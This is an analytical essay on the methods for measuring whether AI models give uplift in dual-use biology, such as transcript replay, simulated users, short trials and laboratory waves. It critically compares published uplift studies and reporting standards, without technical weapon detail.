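Automated grading makes frequent replays affordable, but it needs checking. In the security benchmark, the automated grader agreed closely with experts on facts and less closely on tone. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a grader on instructions for laboratory procedures and called for a more rigorous study of its accuracy. The analysis that UA.News describes found that newer models more strongly prefer their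 own kind of text, so this bias may be growing among graders. Questions with one verifiable answer, like the choice of materials in the cloning task, avoid most of these problems.

That task may not stay usable for long, because Rodriguez and colleagues' post lists the correct choices. A model trained on web pages from after November 2026 could have memorised them. The organisers of a series should keep some decision points secret for later replays.

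### What replay leaves out

Only the first question in a conversation is independent of the old model, because each later question is partly a reaction to what the old model wrote. If the new model had given a better first answer, the participant would have asked something else next, or stopped asking and gone back to the bench.

Researchers can keep the old model's replies in the conversation and have the new model continue from there, but the new model then has to deal with mistakes it might never have made. If they replace those replies with the new model's own, the participant's next message may make no sense because it objects to advice that is no longer in the conversation. Keeping the old replies is usually better for long conversations, since it at least tests whether the new model detects that something has gone wrong. A participant's first question has no earlier replies before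 it, so results for first questions avoid this problem and are worth reporting separately.

People may also ignore good advice. Let *q* be the share of participants who get correct advice at a decision point, *f* the chance that someone chooses correctly after correct advice, and *g* the chance that someone chooses correctly after wrong advice. The share who choose correctly is

$$qf + (1-q)g$$

If *f* and *g* stay the same, this share rises by (*f* − *g*) times the rise in *q*. Suppose correct advice goes from 40% to 90%, with *f* = 0.8 and *g* = 0.2. Correct choices rise from 44% to 74%, or 30 points, although the replay score rises by 50. If at most 41% of people who choose correctly succeed in the laboratory, the success rate rises by at most about 12 points. If *f* is 0.5 because people trust the model less, the success rate rises by at most about 6 points.

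Researchers can estimate *f* and *g* from the old transcripts, but the estimates will tend to exaggerate the effect of the advice, because people who describe their problem well get better advice and probably also use it better. A small experiment would be more reliable. New recruits could read the same harmless problem with either the old model's stored answer or the new model's answer, assigned at random, and then make the choice.

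Finally, a replay has no control arm, and its questions reflect how people used AI in the year they were recruited. Fixed questions help isolate the effect of the model, but they make a replay less useful for judging present risk, since people may now ask better questions, send photographs or hand the whole problem to an agent.

### Simulated users

A simulated user could in principle solve the problem of the next question, because its next message changes when the advice changes. Researchers instruct one model to play a novice with a task, let it talk to the model under test, and score the novice's final decision. Thousands of these conversations can run overnight, with no human participants to pay or tire out.

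The best evidence on whether this works comes from medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems from a set of ten and asked what the condition might be and what to do about it. They randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a source of their choice.

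Working alone, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Some users left important symptoms out of their messages, and some received a correct suggestion but didn't use it. Bean and colleagues found that cheaper tests, namely standard benchmarks of medical knowledge and conversations with simulated patients, would not have predicted this failure.

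The models in that trial are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for a missing detail. So the size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to today's models, or to biology. But the trial tested the simulation method directly, and the method failed. Anyone who wants to use simulated users in an uplift series should have to show that theirs are better.

Researchers can check the simulated novice by having it do the task without an assistant. If real people without AI succeed 18% of the time and the simulated novice succeeds 60% of the time, the model is using biology knowledge that real novices lack, despite being instructed not to. Researchers can also compare simulated conversations with real transcripts from wave 1 on how often the user leaves out a necessary detail, rejects correct advice or gives up.

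Researchers can easily adjust a simulation to match one set of transcripts, so a fairer test would be to tune it on one model's users and then check whether it predicts how people do with another model. The simulator also has to stay the same, because upgrading it along with the model under test would change both the participants and the treatment.

For now, simulated users seem most useful for finding problems, such as main advice that is hard to find in a new model's long answers. Their success rate should not appear on the same chart as results from people.

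### Short trials at a computer

Short trials can include a control arm and real human behaviour, but they leave out laboratory work. In biology, for example, a trial by Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI and SecureBio found an odds ratio of 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

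The trial combined two designs. Ten people without a science or engineering background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Forty-seven people with technical backgrounds did the long programming and design tasks, mostly one each, without alternating. Alternating produces a lot of data from few people, because each person's results with AI are compared with their own results without it. But people still remember the biology they learned with AI when they next work without it, which can make the measured uplift too small.

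A second wave of the same size would detect only a large change. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.245 for the logarithm of the odds ratio, so the standard error of the difference between two such waves is 0.245 × √2, or about 0.35. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise, the second wave's true odds ratio would have to be about 2.6 times the first wave's, or about 11. If accuracy without AI stayed at 5%, accuracy with AI would have to rise from about 18% to 37%.

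Participants in the trial recorded their best guess at regular intervals, so researchers could work out how much of the uplift appears in, say, the first hour. If most of it does, later waves could stop there and compare their results with the first-hour guesses from wave 1. Zhang and colleagues also asked whether safeguards got in the way, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting the information they needed. Asking this in every wave would help show whether safeguards were behind a sudden fall in uplift.

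A repeat would also need to control which models are available and how experienced the participants are. Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through data collection and added to the available models. Only 11% of participants used it, and the analysis found no significant effect, but a stronger model added partway through a wave could make it harder to compare that wave with the next. Some participants also had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which a later wave would have to match. Models working alone often outperformed the novices who used them, so a more practised group could show more uplift with the same models.

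Smaller trials can be very fragile. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), part of the company Reflection's release process for a new model, compares people who used that model with people who used an existing one, Kimi K3, on a hypothetical planning exercise in biology. An expert marked each plan against a list of 14 features. One person in the Kimi group scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined score, so the others must have scored about 10 points between them.

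If there were ten people in the group, its average would be 6.6 with that person and 1.1 without. The new model could look better or worse than Kimi K3 depending on which arm one talented participant was assigned to. Researchers should still keep the outlier, because a rare person who gets very far may be what matters for misuse. They should publish every score and avoid drawing a trend through averages like these. Reflection is also in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

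Short trials and laboratory trials have already produced different results. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift on biology questions with 2025 models, with an odds ratio of 4.16, while the Active Site trial found no clear uplift in the laboratory, also with 2025 models. A forecast that applied the first result to the laboratory would have been badly wrong, although this isn't a clean comparison of the two methods because the participants and tasks also differed.

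### Combining cheap measures with full waves

A reasonable schedule would use the cheapest measures most often:

| When | Measure | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Before or soon after each major release | Fixed benchmarks, with some secret questions | Whether the model alone has improved |
| Within about a month of release | Transcript replay, with simulated users to look for problems | Whether novices' questions get better answers |
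| Every six months | Short trial with a control arm, the new model and the previous one | Whether people make better decisions with those answers |
| Every two years, and earlier after a sharp rise in the other measures | Full laboratory wave | Whether more people succeed at the whole task |

The intervals are a matter of judgement and depend on the budget and on how quickly new models are released. With six months between repeats, the previous commercial model will usually still be available. The full studies are two years apart, so an open-weight model is a safer link between them.

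The schedule works only if researchers design the full wave with the cheaper measures in mind. They need participants' consent to reuse their conversations, and they should save every uploaded file along with the text. They should also record what people used at each decision point, because the original coding of the cloning task went wrong by relying on what people had requested.

Before the full wave starts, researchers should test the cheap measures by using the benchmark, the replay and the latest short trial to forecast the success rate in each arm for every task and every important step. They should publish these forecasts alongside a naive forecast that nothing has changed since the last wave. If the forecasts from the cheap measures are no more accurate than the naive one, those measures should not yet inform release decisions.

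A single overall success rate is not enough to test a forecast made from the interim measures. With 98 people per arm, the uplift estimate has a margin of error of plus or minus 14 percentage points, so a result of 15 points would be compatible with forecasts of both 5 and 25. Predictions for many tasks and steps make a better test, particularly if the full wave includes an old and a new model. Researchers can then see whether the interim measures correctly predicted where the new model would help.

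The computer tasks can substitute for laboratory work only if the AI's effect on computer-task scores matches its effect on laboratory success, and checking this requires several models or several waves. Showing that people who do well on the computer tasks also do well in the laboratory is not enough. That could be true in both arms simply because some people are more able or more diligent, and AI could still raise everyone's score on the computer tasks by 30 points without changing laboratory success.

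A cheap measure that is too poor to estimate uplift may still be good enough to decide when to run a full wave. Suppose uplift rises materially in 20 of 100 six-month periods. If the cheap measure gives a warning in 90% of those 20 periods and a false warning in 30% of the other 80, it will trigger 18 + 24 = 42 full waves instead of 100 and miss only two of the rises.

Nobody would know about those two if full waves took place only after a warning. Some full waves have to run on fixed dates, even when every cheap measure shows no change. Otherwise, researchers can count a cheap measure's false alarms but not the changes it misses, so it will look more reliable than it is.

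When a full wave contradicts the forecast, researchers should be able to tell from the records where the forecast failed. If participants got correct advice but chose wrongly, the replay was accurate but the assumption about how people use advice was wrong, and researchers should measure how they use it in the next short trial. If participants chose correctly but failed at the bench, hands-on skill is the obstacle, and further gains on written tests should count for less in the next forecast. If they never asked the question the replay was built on, perhaps because an agent had already chosen for them, the old transcripts are out of date and researchers should replace them with transcripts from the new wave.

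## Judging a trend drawn from published studies

Nobody seems to have published a series of dual-use uplift studies that was planned as a series from the start, so anyone who wants to know whether uplift is growing has to compare studies that different teams ran for different purposes. The results appear to rise steeply over time, but much of that rise could come from differences between the studies. Two studies in 2024 found no significant uplift, and in 2025 Anthropic reported that its newest model nearly doubled people's scores.

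### The published studies side by side

Both 2024 studies had people plan biological attacks on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) of RAND compared teams that had only the internet with teams that also had one of two unnamed chat models. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) compared people with and without GPT-4.

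*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a pilot study of hands-on laboratory work rather than work on paper. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees who had never done laboratory biology tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein.

Anthropic publishes its trials in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one of these trials, in which participants planned how to acquire a biological weapon. In a second trial, which Anthropic has run with several models, biologists write a protocol for reconstructing a virus.

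| Study | AI system | Participants | Task | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Two unnamed chat models | 36 people in teams of three | Written attack plan | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Written answers on the stages of an attack | About five hours |
| Anthropic acquisition trial, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 8 to 10 contractors per group | Written acquisition plan | Up to two days |
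| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | ChatGPT o1 | 10 employees | Laboratory work with harmless bacteria | About three days per attempt, two attempts |
| Anthropic virology trial, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 21 PhD-level biologists | Written virus protocol | 16 hours over four days |
| Anthropic virology trial, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview | 28 PhD-level biologists | Written virus protocol | 16 hours over three days |

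In every study the control group had the internet without the AI system under test. The other conditions varied more:

| Study | Safeguards | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Active | Experts rated how workable the plans were | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Reduced, in a research version | Marks out of 10 | Accuracy up 0.88 for PhDs and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
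| Anthropic acquisition trial, 2025 | Removed | The consultancy Deloitte marked plans against a rubric | Anthropic could not rule out enough uplift to require stricter safeguards |
| Los Alamos pilot, 2025 | Not stated | Stages completed, then a laboratory test | Three of five finished at the first attempt with AI, one of five without |
| Anthropic virology trial, 2025 | Not stated with the result | Rubric with 18 critical failures | Average score 1.97 times the control group's |
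| Anthropic virology trial, 2026 | Removed for Mythos Preview | Rubric with 18 critical failures | 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 |

The two non-significant results of 2024 don't show that uplift was close to zero, so they are a poor starting point for a trend line. If OpenAI split its 50 biologists evenly, it had 25 per arm, which gives 80% power only for an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations or larger. RAND had about four teams for each condition, so it could have missed even a very large effect.

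The models also refused some requests from RAND's participants, while OpenAI's participants used a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Switching from the first set-up to the second could raise measured uplift even if the models had not improved. The choice of participants may matter just as much. In OpenAI's study, GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by more than three times as much as the students'. If one team had tested the students in 2024 and another had tested the biologists on the same model a year later, a chart of the two results would show uplift more than tripling.

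The Los Alamos pilot gives several uplift figures that could be plotted, all from the same ten people. On the first attempt, three of five people finished with ChatGPT and one of five without it, an uplift of 40 percentage points. After two attempts, the counts were four and three, an uplift of 20 points. The laboratory test then confirmed the protein for three people with ChatGPT and two without. Expressed as ratios, these results are 3.0, 1.33 and 1.5. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large, in either direction, would still occur about half the time.

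Staff in the pilot also helped participants who were stuck, which probably raised the control level. The interface mattered too. In trial runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, and its output repeatedly included an instruction to press a red button that their equipment did not have. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1 with text.

The two larger trials don't provide the missing data between these points, because Active Site's trial measured laboratory work and the trial by Scale AI and SecureBio measured answers given at a computer.

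### Anthropic's virology trial

Anthropic's virology trial comes nearest to a repeated protocol. Graders mark each participant's written protocol for points and count its critical failures, each of which would ruin the whole procedure. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gives the average scores of people assisted by three models, and the ratio of each score to that of a control group. Dividing the score by the ratio gives the control level, and subtracting that gives the difference:

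| Model | Score with AI | Ratio | Implied control score | Difference | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 5.8 |

Every measure improved with each model. But from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the ratio rose by only 8% while the difference rose by nearly half. The groups had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial, and the control level went up.

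Anthropic handled this sensibly by comparing each assisted group with its own control group. If it had divided the Opus 4.5 score by the old control score, the ratio would have been about 2.4. Separate controls don't remove the whole effect of the extra time, though, because time may help one group more than the other. People without AI might use two more days to find what a model would have told them in an hour, which would reduce uplift. People with AI might use the time to check the model's answers, which would increase it. Only a trial of the same model on both schedules could show which happened.

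Anthropic used the task again for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. These elements appear to have stayed the same:

- The task was still a complete written protocol for reconstructing a virus.
- The participants were still PhD-level biologists.
- The control group still had only the internet.
- The rubric still had 18 critical failures.

Several other parts of the protocol changed. Participants still had 16 hours in total, but over three days instead of four. The control group shrank from 11 people to six. Anthropic also added five runs in which Mythos Preview did the task alone. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 averaged by people working with the model.

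The threshold for concern also changed. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic had registered in advance that it would treat either a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first threshold, with a ratio of 1.97, and missed the second, with an average of 5.8 critical failures. The Mythos Preview card gives a single threshold of fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The average of 4.3 is well above that, but it would have met the earlier threshold of 4.5.

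The case for the stricter threshold is reasonable. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the old one, because a single critical failure would probably make a protocol useless and a good written protocol may not lead to success in the laboratory. But a reader who sees only that both models stayed below their thresholds would miss that the second model exceeded the limit set for the first. A threshold based on a ratio also becomes harder to reach as the control level rises.

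### Whether uplift fell with Mythos Preview

One literature review gives average scores of 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without it. The ratio of 1.73 is lower than the 1.97 for Opus 4.5, so the newer, stronger model seems to have helped people less.

The 1.97 matches the Opus 4.5 card, but the 0.37 is doubtful. Anthropic shows the average scores for Mythos Preview in a chart, not in the text, and *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of the card, gives the control score as 0.27. The two numbers add up to 0.64, so whichever is the control score, the other is the difference between it and 0.64. One of the summaries may have confused the control score with the difference.

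The answer decides the direction of the trend:

| | Control score | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| Mythos Preview, if the review is right | 0.37 | 0.27 | 1.73 |
| Mythos Preview, if *Section 2* is right | 0.27 | 0.37 | 2.37 |

Even if the review is right, the lower ratio would be weak evidence of a fall in uplift, because part of the drop would come from the higher control score. If the difference had stayed at 0.33, a control score of 0.37 would give a ratio of 1.89.

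A control group of six people is also very small. If one of them had scored 0.3 lower, the group's average would have been 0.32 and the ratio 2.0. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval runs from about 1.2 to 2.5 for the Mythos Preview ratio and from about 1.5 to 2.6 for the Opus 4.5 ratio.

The count of critical failures points the other way. It fell from 5.6 with Opus 4.5 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. For misuse this count is probably more informative than the points, because a protocol can earn many points for correct detail and still contain one fatal mistake. Even so, none of the participants produced a complete protocol, and all but two had at least four critical failures. (The Opus 4.5 card gives 5.8 for the trial that the later card puts at 5.6. The gap is small, but neither account of the trial explains it.)

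The Opus 4.6 result shows how noisy these comparisons are. People who used it averaged 6.6 critical failures, more than people who used the older Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on the Virology Capabilities Test (0.483 against 0.477), so it was probably not worse at virology. A shorter schedule and two groups of only ten people could easily produce a gap of one failure.

The comparison between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview looks better, since both groups had three days and Anthropic reports them together, so it may be a side-by-side test. However, Anthropic doesn't mention random assignment in its account of the trial, and its card for Opus 4.6 has a separate section on the virology protocol, so that group may have taken part earlier. Anthropic also says the safeguards were off for Mythos Preview but doesn't label the Opus 4.6 group that way. If Opus 4.6 refused some participants'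 requests, part of the 2.3-failure gap comes from the safeguards.

### Trials without a published repeat

Anthropic's other trials are harder to compare across model generations. For Mythos Preview, it ran what it calls an uplift trial, in which ten PhD-level biologists designed catastrophic biological scenarios, all with access to the model. Anthropic describes no control group, so the trial measured how well the biologists did with the model and not uplift, which is how much the model improved their performance. Graders judged the results consistent with those of earlier models.

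Few other developers have published human trials. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed none for DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI. The list omits OpenAI's 2024 study, perhaps because it covers only more recent models.

No chemistry uplift trial repeated across model generations seems to be public. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues included chemical attack plans, but its retest came after new safeguards, not a new model generation. Anthropic had two specialists in chemical weapons defence question Mythos Preview to probe it for dangerous abilities. This kind of test, called red-teaming, has no control group.

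Red-teaming can still provide a crude comparison if the same experts test both models. Some of the experts who assessed Mythos Preview had also tested Opus 4.6, and two of them gave the newer model's plan a higher feasibility score on the same scenario. However, they presumably knew which model they were using, and they had already worked through the scenario.

No one seems to have published a repeat of a cyber security uplift trial with a later model, either. The UK AI Security Institute has tested successive OpenAI models on the same simulated attack, but the models worked without human users. The institute also doesn't appear to have published a repeat of any human uplift study with a newer model, in any field. Unpublished repeats may exist, since companies and governments have security reasons to keep them private.

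The missing studies matter more as the models improve. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did not cross its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment posted on LessWrong, agrees with Anthropic's similar conclusion about the next version but objects that the conclusion rests mostly on human judgement, possibly from fewer than ten experts, with only three on chemical weapons.

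### What the STREAM standard covers

Better reporting would settle some of these questions. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society on STREAM, which has 28 criteria. Assessors give one point for a criterion that a report satisfies and half a point if it does so partially. The criteria fall into six groups:

- Threat relevance covers which danger a test concerns and what score would count as evidence for or against it.
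- Test construction and scoring covers the number of questions, the origin of the rubric, and how well graders agreed.
- Model elicitation covers the exact version, the active safeguards, and the tools and prompts.
- Model performance covers average scores and their uncertainty.
- Baseline performance covers the people whose scores serve as a comparison.
- Interpretation covers what result would have changed the conclusion, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

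All the information has to appear in the report itself, so a link to an earlier paper does not count. This rule is valuable for a series of tests because the conditions of an old test are easy to lose.

The 28 criteria apply to benchmarks, however. McCaslin and colleagues left human uplift studies out of the first version and added only provisional advice, based on interviews with people who had run such studies. The advice is to report how the task was chosen, where participants were found, what training they had, which safeguards were active, and how the team dealt with rule-breaking. For random assignment, dropout and analysis plans, it refers readers to existing standards for medical trials.

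Neither the criteria nor the advice includes listing what changed since the last trial, which is what someone comparing two trials most needs to know. A version for human studies should require that list, along with the average score, standard deviation and number of people in every arm, printed in the text. Readers would then know whether the Mythos Preview control group scored 0.27 or 0.37.

STREAM also measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer can meet every criterion with a badly designed study if the report lets readers see the design's flaws.

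### Secrecy and comparison

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A rubric that lists 18 ways for a virus protocol to fail is also a list of mistakes to avoid. Example answers would be even more dangerous to publish. Published tasks can also end up in the training data of later models. Even a general statement about where AI helps most could draw attention to the weak points in society's defences.

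But secrecy makes it easy for a protocol to change unnoticed. A company could swap a task for a harder one, or instruct its graders differently, and outsiders would see only a lower score. This can happen without any intent to mislead, because staff change and the people running the third trial may not know exactly how their predecessors ran the first.

The conflict between openness and security is smaller than it looks, because most of the information needed to compare trials would not help anyone build a weapon. Developers could publish, for every trial, the number of days allowed, the size of the control group and the standard deviation of the scores, and keep the task and the model answers secret.

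For the rest, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give the sensitive details to an independent body, such as an AI security institute, and print its statement in the report. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* goes further and calls for an outside assessor to see all the non-public data, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. According to the review, Anthropic gave outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, but disclosed no such assessment of chemical and biological risks.

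Ideally, the same body should check every wave in a series, since confirming that one trial was sound doesn't establish that two trials were alike. It could also keep the old answers and have current graders mark them again. Developers could add a digital fingerprint of the task and rubric to each report, which is a short code calculated from a file that changes if a single letter is altered. Readers could then compare the codes in two reports to check that the files are identical without seeing them. Some independent regrading would still be necessary, because the code can't show whether graders applied the rubric in the same way.

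### A checklist for joining two results

A line between two points implies that they measure the same quantity. These questions test whether they do, starting with the ones that can end the comparison soonest:

1. Can readers find or calculate the scores with and without AI in both studies? If not, they cannot compare uplift.
2. Did participants do the same task, and did graders apply the same standard? If not, someone has to equate the tasks or regrade the answers first.
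3. Did participants have the same time, materials and number of attempts?
4. Did researchers recruit the same kind of people, with similar experience of AI?
5. Did the control groups have the same resources, and were the safeguards on or off in both studies?
6. Does uplift move in the same direction as a difference and as a ratio?
7. Is the change larger than its margin of error?
8. Did any group in the later study use the earlier model?

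If the answer to question 3, 4 or 5 is no, a trend line is still possible, provided researchers have measured how much the change in conditions affects the results. The answers to questions 6 and 7 determine whether the line shows a rise or a fall. Unless the answer to question 8 is yes, the line can show that uplift changed but not how much of the change came from the model.

The apparent fall from 1.97 to 1.73 comes from comparing Opus 4.5 in 2025 with Mythos Preview in 2026. Both trials had a control group, but the later control score is disputed, so the first question has no firm answer yet. The task and the number of critical failures match. The unexplained change from 5.8 to 5.6 suggests that someone regraded, corrected or excluded something.

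The answer to the third question is clearly no, because participants had one day less and nobody has measured how much difference that day made. The participants had similar qualifications, but the accounts of the two trials don't cover their experience with AI. Both control groups had only the internet. Anthropic aims to measure uplift against the tools of 2023, but it does not explain how it kept AI answers in search results away from the later group. The safeguards were off for Mythos Preview, but it is unclear whether they were off for Opus 4.5.

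The difference and the ratio both fall if the control score was 0.37, and both rise if it was 0.27. With groups of six to twelve people, neither change is likely to exceed its margin of error. The 2026 trial also had no new group using Opus 4.5.

These two results belong on a chart as separate points, with their conditions written next to them and no line between them. Anthropic could improve the comparison with little effort by publishing every participant's score and having its current graders regrade the 21 protocols from 2025. To find out how the lost day affected the results, it would have to run new groups, with and without Opus 4.5, on the three-day schedule.
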